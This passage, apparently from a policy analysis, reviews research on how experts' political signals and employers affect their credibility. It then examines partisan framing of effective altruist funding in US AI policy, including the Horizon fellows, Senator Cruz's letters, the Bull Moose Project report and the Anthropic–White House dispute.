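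Some of the same team then tested other subjects in *Controversy matters* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2017), which asked 2,453 American adults about scientists who discussed flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. Each scientist either gave only information or also supported a solution, which was either uncontroversial or controversial. The team later found errors in its data and published new figures in *Correction* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2019), which left the interpretation unchanged. Compared with giving only information, supporting a controversial solution lowered credibility by 0.38 on the study's scale for flu and raised it by 0.26 for severe weather. For climate change, the most partisan of the four subjects, the difference was almost zero (−0.01).

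The severe weather result is encouraging for experts who want to speak up. Beall and colleagues found that people's reactions depended a lot on the motives they attributed to the scientist, especially whether the scientist seemed to want to serve the public or to persuade it. This evidence suggests that an expert who leaves government to keep working on a danger to the public could gain some trust by explaining the choice well.

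### Political posts and personal profiles

In *Politicized Scientists*, Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024) studied a form of expression somewhere between advocacy and an endorsement. They found that 44% of almost 98,000 American academics on Twitter had taken a side on at least one of five political issues between 2016 and 2022. They then tested how taking sides affects scientists' reputations.

In one study, 1,704 Americans rated the credibility of five fictional scientists from 0 to 10. Each scientist's profile gave a gender, field, rank and university, followed by a Twitter biography and a real tweet that made the scientist look strongly Democratic, moderately Democratic, neutral, moderately Republican or strongly Republican.

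On average, people considered the neutral scientist the most credible. The strong Democrat scored 11% lower and the moderate Democrat 7% lower. Republican scientists lost more, 39% for strong supporters and 9% for moderate ones. But the averages combine people who shared the scientist's politics with people who didn't, and the effects are clearer when the two groups are separate:

| Scientist's apparent politics | Change in credibility among Republican participants | Change among Democratic participants |
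|---|---|---|
| Moderate Democrat | −16% | Little change |
| Strong Democrat | −26% | Little change |
| Moderate Republican | +3% | −18% |
| Strong Republican | −12% | −60% |

The first two figures in the Republican column matter most for former Biden officials, because they show how Republicans judge experts who seem to be Democrats. Republicans found a scientist 16% less credible after a moderate signal that the scientist was a Democrat. A stronger signal reduced credibility further, but Republicans still didn't dismiss the scientist entirely. They were also 18% to 30% less willing to read an article by a Democratic scientist.

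Alabrese and colleagues repeated the main experiment with 2,000 other people and got the same results. They also report little sign that one profile affected the ratings of the next. Still, seeing five scientists in a row with different politics may have drawn participants' attention to a detail they would overlook in an ordinary biography. A reader of a technical report usually sees only a name and an employer.

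The 128 scientists surveyed for the same study expected a larger loss of credibility than the experiment found. Former officials may also overestimate the harm to their reputations and turn down useful jobs as a result.

### Why the findings differ

Zhang, Kotcher and Alabrese seem to disagree about whether experts can take sides in public. Zhang reconciles the endorsement results with Kotcher's by placing kinds of advocacy on a scale, an idea from Donner. Supporting a policy is fairly mild advocacy. Telling people how to vote to get that policy is near the far end of the scale and carries the greatest risk of alienating people with other politics.

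This is plausible, but the designs of the experiments probably explain some of the difference too. Every version of Dave Wilson posted about climate change, which many Americans already associated with Democrats. If participants guessed his politics from the subject, they would have learned little more from a call for action. By contrast, *Nature*'s endorsement surprised many people. The experiments also took place in 2014 and 2021, and Americans may have become quicker to spot a party allegiance between those years.

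Even mild signals of party preference can reduce an expert's credibility. In a further experiment, Alabrese and colleagues showed people economists who shared research on a political subject, some of whom also revealed a party preference. Republicans found economists less credible when they shared research that conflicted with Republican views, even without a party signal, and less credible still when they also seemed to lean left. Experts who talk only about research may therefore still lose credibility, but probably less than if they also showed support for a party.

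How easily people can check the expert's work should also matter. Alabrese and colleagues refer to an economic model in which audiences rely more on a source's apparent bias when they can't verify its claims later. That is a problem for people who test AI models, because outsiders may lack access to the model, the skill to repeat the test, or clearance to read the results. They can then judge the test only by who ran it.

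### The name on the report

A job differs from a tweet as a signal because it comes from the institution rather than the expert's own words. In the closest experiment, Carey Doberstein, a political scientist at the University of British Columbia, asked civil servants in the province to rate the credibility of policy studies. For half of them, he switched the institutions named as authors and left the text unchanged, according to UBC Okanagan's *Do think-tanks matter?* (2016). Many civil servants rated a study as more credible when it appeared to come from a university than from a think tank or an advocacy group.

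These readers weighed policy research for a living, yet the institution's name changed their opinion of identical work. In Public Health Post's *Do Think Tanks Matter?*, Doberstein concluded that many of them seemed to think most think tank research lacked credibility. A former government scientist who moves to a think tank may therefore lose some influence with officials even if nobody connects the think tank with a party. A move to a university would probably avoid that loss.

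But Doberstein tested kinds of institution rather than party ties, and asked about reports, not the people who wrote them. The experiment therefore can't show whether readers start to distrust an expert's earlier work after the expert changes jobs. Such distrust would be the most serious consequence for CAISI, because its past test results would lose value each time a staff member left for an opposition-aligned organization.

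In the Twitter experiment, Alabrese and colleagues also found that scientists at prestigious universities such as Harvard and Berkeley seemed more credible than those at less prestigious ones. The advantage disappeared for politically neutral scientists, and for strong Republicans a prestigious university reduced credibility. People seem to combine an employer's name with what they already think about the person, so the same job could make one expert more credible and another less so.

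An expert's funders can matter as much as the employer. Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2024), in *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, surveyed economists and a representative sample of Americans about papers whose authors had a financial, professional or ideological stake in the result. On average, a conflict of interest reduced trust in an economics paper's conclusions by 30%. Some loss of trust is reasonable if authors with a stake produce slanted results, so the team compared the reduction with the actual bias in conflicted papers in economics and medicine. The 30% figure covers several kinds of conflict, so it doesn't show how much less people would trust an AI expert paid by a donor with known political views.

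### What the two parties read

Party labels matter in practice only if they affect what policymakers use. Furnas, LaPira and Wang (2025), in *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy*, examined 49,345 congressional committee reports and hearing documents and 191,118 documents from 121 American think tanks with a clear ideology. They matched each document to the scientific papers it cited.

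Documents from committees under Democratic control were about 1.8 times as likely to cite science as those from committees under Republican control. Documents from left-leaning think tanks were more than five times as likely to cite science as those from right-leaning ones. When a committee passed from Republican to Democratic control, it cited an average of 196 more papers over the next two years.

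The two parties also cited different papers. Only 5% to 6% of the papers appeared in documents from both sides, less than half the 12% to 13% that Furnas and colleagues would expect if party made no difference. Differences in subject explain only part of this gap. A left-leaning and a right-leaning think tank that both wrote about the minimum wage cited 62 papers between them, with only one in common. In a follow-up study, *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential*, Furnas and Wang (2026) examined the papers that both sides cite. These made up 6.7% of almost 200,000 cited papers, according to Kellogg Insight's *Divided in Politics, United in Science*.

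An AI expert who joins a left-leaning think tank is likely to reach mainly Democrats, however good the research is, but may still gain influence. In *The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States*, Kim, Furnas and Wang (2026) studied 2 million policy documents and found that think tanks supply more science-based policy knowledge to government than any other source, though their output has become more polarized. That helps explain why an expert might take the job and accept a smaller Republican audience.

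These studies don't show that the employer's label causes the divide. Left-leaning think tanks may choose subjects that interest Democrats, and Furnas and colleagues note that most scientists are Democrats, which could affect what they study. A citation also doesn't prove that a paper changed a policymaker's mind. And the 2025 study left out think tanks without a clear ideology, the category many AI safety groups would claim.

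Furnas and colleagues also surveyed about 3,500 people who work in or around government, including congressional staff, civil servants, lobbyists and political journalists. Among Democrats, 96% at least partly trusted scientists to produce unbiased and accurate knowledge, compared with 64% of Republicans. Only 10% of Republicans trusted them completely, compared with 44% of Democrats. But in both parties, these insiders trusted scientists more than ordinary voters did. Experiments on the general public may therefore exaggerate how strongly a Republican committee aide would react to an expert's new employer. Insiders also know the job market better and are more likely to realize that several colleagues left for the same reason.

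### Why a job is a weaker signal

Changing jobs is weaker evidence of party loyalty than endorsing a candidate. An endorsement has few explanations other than politics, but people take jobs for the salary, the colleagues, the city or the work. An audience also has to know that the employer leans toward a party before it can infer the expert's politics from the job.

In the illustrative calculation, suppose loyal experts would publicly endorse a candidate 60% of the time and other experts 5% of the time. One endorsement would then raise the observer's estimate that an expert is loyal from 20% to 75%, slightly more than five independent job moves would. Zhang's results are therefore better treated as an upper limit on the harm from one expert's move than as a prediction of it. The 16% loss that moderate Democrats suffered among Republicans in the Twitter experiment may be closer to that harm,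 but even those profiles contained an explicit political message.

A job lasts longer than a news story about an endorsement. The employer's name appears on every report the expert publishes and comes up every time the expert testifies to Congress. This repetition gives more people the chance to notice the connection and may help them remember it, though it isn't new evidence of loyalty.

No published experiment seems to have tested directly whether a former official loses credibility by joining an opposition-aligned organization, or to have varied only an AI expert's employer or funder. Recent experiments on trust in AI have looked at the technology or the companies instead. Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho, in *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies*, varied the characteristics of AI companies, such as their standards and the quality of their data. DiGiuseppe and Robison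 (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT about a mistaken belief they held on economic policy. ChatGPT was less persuasive when the researchers had portrayed it as politically biased, but people may respond differently to accusations of bias against a human expert with a long public career.

A fairly simple experiment could test directly whether people read politics into an expert's employer. Researchers could give participants the same biography of a government AI tester and change only the next employer, choosing among a university, an AI company, a nonpartisan nonprofit and a think tank with party ties. They could then ask about the tester's loyalties, the reliability of the tests done in government, and whether Congress should fund the office. Some participants should read about one departure and others about five.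 Telling half of the second group that a single employer hired the whole team would show whether people correct for a shared cause when they know about it. If they do, former officials could limit the damage by explaining publicly why they moved together. Otherwise, spreading out across employers would protect them better, though it would break up the team.

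## Effective altruist funding as a party label

Experts can acquire a party label because of donors they have never met. A donor funds a grantmaker, the grantmaker funds a nonprofit, and the nonprofit employs an expert or lends one to a government office. An observer who knows the donor's politics may trace the funding to the expert and assume that the expert shares them.

In AI safety, these funding chains often start with Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who give to Democratic campaigns as individuals and to research and policy groups through Coefficient Giving. Their politics become weaker evidence of an expert's politics with each step between them and the expert. A grantmaker can fund people who disagree with its donors, a nonprofit may have other supporters, and an expert on loan to a senator takes instructions from the senator. The funding is still some evidence, because a group that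 depends on one funder has a reason not to upset it, and funders tend to choose people who already share their priorities.

Some critics link people to effective altruism through long chains of association, in which each fact can be accurate and still reveal little about the person at the end. Wang (2026), in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, written for the conservative student newspaper Stanford Review, examined a nonprofit that had helped organize an open letter from AI company employees. Wang linked its leaders to effective altruism through old jobs, political donations and an account on the movement's web forum. One of them, Page Hedley, worked from 2024 to 2025 at Longview Philanthropy, which had received $17.9 million from a fund set up by Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. But FTX collapsed in 2022, so Longview received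 the money well before Hedley worked there.

### From Moskovitz to the Biden White House

The best-documented link is between effective altruist funding and Biden's White House. In April 2026 the Washington Examiner reported on Jason Matheny's hiring there, using records obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. Coefficient gave Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) $97 million between 2019 and 2021, almost all of the center's funding. Matheny, CSET's founding director, joined the White House in March 2021. He then used the federal staff-loan law to bring in Ben Buchanan, who ran a CSET project on AI and cybersecurity, and asked him to help shape AI policy.

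The Examiner also pointed to a commercial connection. Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's $124 million first funding round, about when Matheny and Buchanan joined the government. Buchanan later helped design limits on exports of advanced chips to China, and in 2025 Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep such limits. Buchanan now advises Anthropic, which makes the connection look closer.

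Buchanan's pay arrangement is less damaging than it has been made to sound. Georgetown kept paying his salary and benefits while he worked at the White House, but the federal government reimbursed the university every month, so taxpayers covered the cost rather than CSET's donor. A manager did still hire a former colleague from a center that relied on one donor. That is a fair reason to ask how wide the search for candidates was, but it isn't evidence that the donor gave orders.

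Buchanan told the Examiner that he followed every legal and ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff." He also pointed out that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. The Examiner asked RAND for comment from Matheny, who now runs it, and printed no reply. It acknowledged that donors often support people who already agree with them. Moskovitz promised in 2023 to put any profit from Anthropic into philanthropy. In 2025 he moved his stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest.

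### The Horizon fellows

Criticism of this network started as a complaint about industry. Brendan Bordelon (2023), in Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, reported that Coefficient was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Coefficient did this through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit it had in effect created in 2022 with a grant of nearly $3 million. The fellows' hosts included Republican senators Mike Rounds and Todd Young and Democratic senators Martin Heinrich and Richard Blumenthal.

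The critics Bordelon cited were worried about policy and conflicts of interest, not about Democrats. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, thought that focusing on human extinction would distract Congress from bias, misinformation and privacy. She also warned that licensing advanced AI would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from competitors. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who called the extinction worry "speculative science fiction", had co-written the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, saw a conflict of interest in fellows writing rules that might benefit their backers.

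Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, answered that the program had no policy goals, did not screen applicants for their views on AI risk and did not choose which congressional offices fellows joined. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Coefficient, said that it had no active part in selecting or placing fellows and that many of its AI grantees did not share its worries about catastrophe. He argued that licensing would cost the largest developers most. Zwetsloot's denial of screening is in some tension with a Coefficient document from August 2022, which said that the program would consider people who shared the funder's interest in catastrophic risks, but also that it valued ideological diversity and did not expect any particular worldview.

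The complaint changed as other outlets repeated it. Fortune (2023) kept the emphasis on ties to AI companies. The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet, credited the same Politico story but called the funder "left-wing", which turned a story about corporate influence into one about ideology. Two years later, the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* focused on effective altruists but reused Stretton's quotation about the AI industry.

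That article also contains some of the best evidence against a party label. It reported that nine Horizon fellows were in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and that the conservative Heritage Foundation had recruited fellows too. Some fellows had published essays that criticized apocalyptic arguments about AI. One of the Republican hosts, Senator Jim Banks of Indiana, introduced a bill in August 2025 to give American buyers priority over foreign ones for the most advanced chips. His office didn't say whether the fellow had worked on it. Limits on chip exports appeal both to Republicans who worry about China and to effective altruists who worry about AI, so an official's support for them doesn't show which group the official belongs to.

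### Letters from Congress

The first congressional complaint about the AI Safety Institute's choice of partners came from both parties. In December 2023, leaders of the House Science Committee asked how the institute would award research money, according to Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST's new AI grant funding* (2023). A spokeswoman for the committee's Republican chairman, Frank Lucas, said NIST had told staff that it planned to fund two outside groups with no apparent competition. The news report *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* connected the letter to RAND, which had received more than $15 million from Coefficient that year. The lawmakers cited a RAND paper on AI and biological weapons as a worrying example of research without academic peer review.

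This dispute was about procurement and scientific standards, and it didn't turn the lawmakers against the office. In February 2024, Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat behind the letter, joined two other Democrats and three Republicans in requesting an extra $10 million for the institute, according to the Office of Rep. Haley Stevens' *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership* (2024).

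Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, eventually took a more partisan approach, but a progressive could have written much of what he said at first. In a July 2024 letter to the Commerce Department (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), he called Moskovitz a leader of effective altruism and said that he was paying the salaries of fellows in three parts of the government. Cruz concluded that "large AI technology companies" were shaping Biden's policy for their own benefit. The committee's press release was headlined *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*.

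By September, two months before the presidential election, the charge was of ties to Democrats. In a letter to Matheny, Cruz connected RAND's funding from Coefficient, its work on Biden's AI order and its earlier research on misinformation to what he described as the administration's censorship of conservatives. He referred to NIST's "woke AI 'safety' standards" and said it was unsurprising that leaders of these organizations and companies were funding Kamala Harris's campaign. The letter wrongly describes Coefficient as the charitable arm of AI companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, when most of Coefficient's money comes from Moskovitz and Tuna. RAND did help with the order, though its spokesman described the help as initial recommendations for some provisions. Another RAND spokesman had told Bordelon in 2023 that strict rules stop any funder from influencing its findings.

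Cruz also asked Biden's attorney general to investigate the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British nonprofit, for possible breaches of the law on foreign agents. The headline of the Senate Commerce Committee's press release, *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy*, mentions neither Democrats nor technology companies. Cruz had therefore described AI safety groups as tools of big companies, of Democrats and of Europeans. Throughout his letters he opposed regulating AI, and the party label was one of several arguments he made.

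### The Bull Moose Project's figures

The broadest attempt to equate EA money with the Democratic Party is Bull Moose Project's *The $43 Billion Machine*, released in late April 2026. It claims that a small group of donors connected to effective altruism and Anthropic has given more than $611 million in political donations, 99.8% of it to Democrats. It puts Moskovitz's total at $135 million, with nothing for Republicans.

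The figure for Moskovitz looks broadly right. According to Mount (2016), Moskovitz and Tuna said they were giving $20 million because they thought Republican positions, especially on immigration, would hurt citizens and non-citizens alike. The Forward's *Facebook Co-Founder Dustin Moskovitz Gives $35M to Hillary Clinton and Demcrats* reported that the total for that election passed $35 million. Business Insider put the couple's donations for the 2018 elections at $7.7 million, again to Democrats. Fortune (2024), using federal election records from 2020 to September 2024, found that Moskovitz had given Democrats more than $55 million. These tallies come to about $98 million. Donations late in the 2024 campaign and afterward could account for much of the remaining $37 million, but the tallies don't confirm the exact total.

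The 99.8% figure is much less reliable, partly because the Bull Moose Project applies it to two different groups. The report's summary applies it to the whole class of donors, which includes the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings. Buzzetti's press release, *Bull Moose Project Releases New Report on the Pervasive Influence*, applies it to Anthropic's founders, board and employees, and the two groups would have the same percentage only by coincidence.

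The choice of donors also affects the result. Hoffman gave Democrats more than $55 million in the period Fortune examined, so including him raises the Democratic share but provides no evidence about people who work on AI safety. Jaan Tallinn and Vitalik Buterin, two of the field's other large donors, have no comparable record because they aren't American, and US law generally bars foreign citizens who live abroad from giving to campaigns. Bankman-Fried, whom the report does include, told an interviewer in 2022 that he had given about as much to Republicans as to Democrats but had hidden the Republican donations. He is a convicted fraudster, so his claim may be unreliable. But if it is even partly true, the real Democratic share is lower, because the reported figures leave only about $1.2 million (0.2% of $611 million) for recipients other than Democrats.

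More recent records also show some money supporting Republicans. Jan Leike, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, gave $100,000 to a political action committee (PAC) that supports Republicans who favor AI safeguards, according to Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026). The PAC had raised $8.4 million by the end of September, most of it from an advocacy group that doesn't have to name its donors. This money is small compared with Moskovitz's giving and doesn't make Anthropic's staff politically balanced, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that the movement funds only one party.

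The larger problem is that the Bull Moose Project mixes campaign donations with charitable grants. Its press release says that the groups have spent $6 billion in support of Democrats and left-wing causes, yet by the report's own count, political donations equal about a tenth of that. Coefficient's grants account for $3.9 billion, and the law doesn't let charities spend money on candidates. Charitable money can still influence politics, since it pays for research and for fellows who work on legislation. But a grant that places a fellow with a Republican senator is not a donation to the Democratic Party. The Bull Moose Project also complains that EA groups are promoting copies of a California AI law in Utah, Nebraska, Florida, Georgia and Tennessee. All five states had Republican governors at the time, so they were unlikely places to pursue a Democratic agenda.

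Bull Moose Project's *Quarterly Update, Q2 2026* (2026) describes the group as a fixture in "the populist-conservative policy conversation". In its report, the group calls for federal law to override state AI rules, which AI companies have long wanted. The report's summary and press release attack "dark money" but don't name who paid for the research. The New York Post repeated the report's figures beside a quotation from the head of Build American AI, an industry group, in a story excerpted by Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*. The report is one side's case in a fight over regulation, though that doesn't make its numbers wrong.

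### The attack from the left

Progressives still attack effective altruism with the complaint about industry that Raji made in 2023. They would have little reason to do so if the movement were simply a branch of the Democratic Party. *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026), published in the left-leaning New Republic, argues that Silicon Valley's elite adopted the philosophy because it justified the oligarchy they wanted. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) argues that the movement is too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI.

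These critics use much of the same evidence as conservatives. They cite Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic as proof of corporate capture, while conservatives cite it as proof of a left-wing machine. Bordelon listed several more ties, including Coefficient's $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017 and the marriage of Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. These ties are real and justify asking about conflicts of interest, but they are poor evidence of party loyalty.

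In a 2024 survey, 70% of effective altruists leaned left, according to *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026). Democrat is therefore a reasonable first guess for an effective altruist's party, but a worse guess for someone who only works for a group with effective altruist funding.

### Attempts to reach conservatives

Funders and the groups they support have tried to appear less tied to one party. Horizon, for example, has placed people in Republican offices and at Heritage. Public First, a network of PACs that backs AI safeguards, has leaders from both parties. Former Democratic congressman Brad Carson leads its Democratic arm and former Republican congressman Chris Stewart leads its Republican arm, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*. The nonprofit behind the network says it has raised $80 million, and $20 million of that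 came from Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

Critics can see outreach as a disguise. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* makes this charge against Humans First, which presents itself as a nonpartisan movement to give ordinary people a say over AI. Two employees of the Center for AI Safety, Oliver Zhang and Arunim Agarwal, incorporated the group, and Coefficient has given the center more than $12 million. Joe Allen, a correspondent for Steve Bannon's *War Room*, became a co-founder. Allen had attended a January 2026 conference in New Orleans that produced a declaration on AI. Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck signed it, as did the AFL-CIO labor federation and the Progressive Democrats of America.

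The Dossier's strongest point is about openness. It reports that Zhang and Agarwal do not appear on the Humans First website and that early posts on the group's Instagram account showed mostly staff from EA-aligned organizations. A movement that claims to speak for ordinary people should tell them who started it. But the article has thin evidence for calling Humans First "a censorship vehicle". The activities it lists are town halls, campaigns against corporate influence and support for state bills on AI rights. It also concedes that Bannon and Beck may hold their views sincerely and reached them by a conservative and religious route.

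Under this kind of criticism, EA-funded groups look partisan if they work only with Democrats and look like infiltrators if they recruit conservatives. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* calls for more disclosure, which would at least remove the charge of secrecy. But naming donors would also give critics more links to trace, and some known donors already have connections to effective altruism.

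In *The Flood*, an essay on the wealth that AI employees will gain when their companies go public, Leicht argues for more funders. A tight cluster of EA-style organizations gives opponents a single target to raise money against. Leicht writes that a right-leaning presidential candidate might listen to a donor who cares about AI safety, but not to one with roots in the Democratic establishment. New funders with conservative histories would have an easier time than old funders with conservative employees. This seems right, because observers who trace money look at the original donor, and a Republican fellow can't change that donor's voting record. The drawback is that independent funders would sometimes work against each other, which Leicht accepts, and he even welcomes some of the competition.

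### What the label means to Republicans

In September 2026 the Trump administration attacked effective altruism by name. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reported that the Pentagon posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and that Emil Michael, a senior defense official, called the ideology behind the push for AI safety "pretty dystopian". The administration objected that the movement's ideas would make America fall behind China. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had made a similar case in November 2025, when he said that a small circle of donors had manufactured the public's distrust of AI (Fortune, 2025). These attacks present effective altruists as doomsayers and a threat to national strength, and being a Democrat at most makes the charge worse.

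Republican officials see the EA and Democratic labels as overlapping but distinct. Members of Congress who hosted Horizon fellows evidently did not treat EA money as a sign of loyalty to the other party, or did not mind if it was. Officials who want to speed up AI development object to the movement's goals, and would presumably object even if Republicans held them. Populist conservatives are split. The Bull Moose Project treats EA and Democratic money as part of the same political operation, while Bannon signed a declaration that EA-linked organizers helped produce.

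An individual expert may find the EA label harder to rebut than a party label. Someone accused of being a Democrat can point to Republican employers or a voter registration. Neither answers the charge of belonging to a network that hides its influence, since critics can treat a job with a Republican as evidence of infiltration. Because Moskovitz's own donations have gone to Democrats, critics can also add the party label when it is useful, as Cruz did just before the 2024 election.

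Politico's report, the House letter and Cruz's letters all appeared before Trump returned to office, and they focused on who had funded people before or during their government work. Matheny had moved to RAND by then, but Buchanan was still in the White House. Officials who joined EA-funded groups after January 2025 therefore gave critics more material for an existing case.

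## How past employers and donations are used to exclude people

A party label does an expert little practical harm until someone who controls jobs or contracts acts on it. Members of Congress can complain about an expert's funders, but the White House can refuse to hire the expert, and its staff have several ways to look up a candidate's past. The two best-documented disputes were about the Biden officials Anthropic hired and a former Anthropic employee whom the Commerce Department had chosen to run CAISI.

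### The complaint about Anthropic's hiring

By May 2025, White House officials had criticized Anthropic at a meeting for hiring several former Biden staffers, including Elizabeth Kelly and Tarun Chhabra. Albergotti (2025) reported this in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill*, citing one person familiar with the meeting. Officials also complained that Anthropic was lobbying Congress against a bill to stop states from regulating AI, and they disliked chief executive Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would wipe out half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years.

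Two people gave The Information a similar account of the irritation over the hires. In June 2025, after months of searching, Anthropic came close to hiring a Republican for its top government relations job. It then dropped the candidate and promoted Sarah Heck, who had worked in the Obama administration. Jack Clark, a co-founder, said the company was bringing in someone else as its main contact in Washington but declined to give that person's name or party.

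David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, took three of the Biden hires as a sign that Anthropic would not go along with his agenda, according to a Wall Street Journal profile summarized in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Distances Company From Trump Administration* (Crouse, 2025). Sacks was inferring an employer's politics from its staff, while the experiments on credibility mostly concern inferences about staff from their employer. Each inference can reinforce the other. If a company looks partisan because it hired former officials, its other employees can then look partisan too, even if they never worked for a politician.

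The dispute became public in October 2025, when Clark published an essay about the dangers of AI and Sacks accused Anthropic of using fear to obtain regulations that would suit its own business. A few days later, Sacks denied that the administration was targeting the company and said Anthropic had chosen to present itself as Trump's enemy. According to CryptoRank, he cited Amodei's comparison of Trump to a "feudal warlord," Amodei's endorsement of Kamala Harris in 2024, Anthropic's articles against the administration's positions on state laws and chip exports, and its hiring of several former Biden officials to manage its policy team. In another post, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*, Sacks said these staff were there to "lobby for the old Biden AI agenda."

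Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser on AI, extended the charge from one company to the whole field. He argued that effective altruists and the AI safety lobby had traditionally allied with the left and were angry about losing influence (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

### Anthropic's reply

A week after Sacks's first post, Amodei (2025) argued in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* that every major AI company had hired policy experts from both parties and that Anthropic chose people for their competence. Axios' *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash* summarized this as a claim to have hired senior former Trump officials, but Amodei wrote only that the company had hired Republicans as well as Democrats and that its advisory council included senior people from Trump's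 administration. A seat on an advisory council is a weaker tie than a full-time job, so the reply did not quite match the complaint.

Anthropic's spending on lobbyists is better evidence that it sought support from both parties. According to the Washington Examiner, it had paid almost $1 million since 2023 to two lobbying firms founded by Republicans, and about $250,000 to a firm aligned with Democrats. Its in-house lobbyists included Mary Croghan, a former senior Republican aide on the judiciary committee, and Rachel Appleton, who had worked in Biden's Justice Department.

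The rest of Amodei's statement was about policy. Anthropic had praised Trump's AI Action Plan and supported his efforts to expand energy production. It had a two-year agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million, and it was offering its Claude models to federal agencies for $1. Amodei said Anthropic had opposed only one provision of Trump's 2025 budget bill, a ten-year ban on state AI laws, and that the Senate had removed it by 99 votes to 1. He also cited two Republican senators, Tom Cotton and Josh Hawley, who shared his opposition to selling advanced chips to China.

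These examples weaken the claim that Anthropic was promoting a Democratic agenda, since many Republicans in Congress took the same side. They are weaker evidence against Sacks's complaint that the company opposed the administration, because a president can disagree with senators from his own party. Anthropic was also the only major AI developer to back SB 53, a California law that requires the largest developers to publish their safety procedures. Sacks saw state laws like it as a threat to American competitiveness.

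### How much the hires mattered

The government kept doing business with Anthropic after officials complained about its staff. The White House meeting took place in spring 2025, the Pentagon reached its agreement with the company that July, and the $1 offer to agencies followed in August. These deals suggest that the hires alone did not make Anthropic unacceptable to the government.

The break came in early 2026, for a different reason. Talks collapsed over how the Pentagon could use Anthropic's models in classified settings, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). Amodei objected to some weapons uses because he thought AI was not yet reliable enough, and to some surveillance uses because he thought the law had not caught up with the technology. In late February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth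 said he would label Anthropic a supply chain risk, a designation the government usually reserves for foreign adversaries. Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) reported that within hours OpenAI signed the deal Anthropic had refused.

Sacks's most widely read post about the Biden hires received almost 60 million views, according to MRC Free Speech America. He published it on March 1, two days after Trump's order, so it can't have caused the order. It gave the public a partisan explanation for a dispute about military contracts, and conservative media repeated it.

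By the Revolving Door Project's count, OpenAI has hired more of Biden's senior officials than Anthropic has, yet it replaced Anthropic at the Pentagon. This suggests that such hires do little damage to a company that otherwise gets along with the administration. But the comparison is imperfect, because Anthropic hired people who had shaped Biden's AI policy, while OpenAI's best-known recruits came from defense and chip manufacturing. The companies also differed in more than their staff, since OpenAI had opposed state regulation.

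Ben Buchanan's case shows why nobody can fully separate the hires from the policy disputes. He had helped design limits on chip exports to China and the Gulf states. The Trump administration reversed the Gulf policy and agreed to let the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia import hundreds of thousands of advanced chips. Albergotti's source said Buchanan, by then an adviser to Anthropic, opposed the deal. An official who resented Buchanan's role might have been reacting to his past employer, his current argument, or both.

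Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported that the Pentagon dispute was partly due to negotiators disliking each other, which makes it harder to tell how much the hires mattered. The hires probably made officials less willing to give Anthropic the benefit of the doubt, but the available evidence doesn't show that the company lost a contract because of them.

### Collin Burns's four days at CAISI

Burns, a researcher, had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic. In April 2026, about two months after Trump's order against Anthropic, the Commerce Department chose him as director of CAISI. He lost the job within days, and there are two accounts of why.

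The Washington Post reported that the White House forced Burns out after four days because of his time at Anthropic. According to a summary in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, officials acted when they realized that he had worked there. The Commerce Department's account gives no reason. In *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), an official said that the department had decided to "move in a different direction" and thanked Burns for his willingness to serve. By this account, the department picked Chris Fall while Burns was still completing new-employee paperwork and checks. Mitchell's article, in the conservative Daily Signal, said that Burns would leave CAISI before the outlet corrected it.

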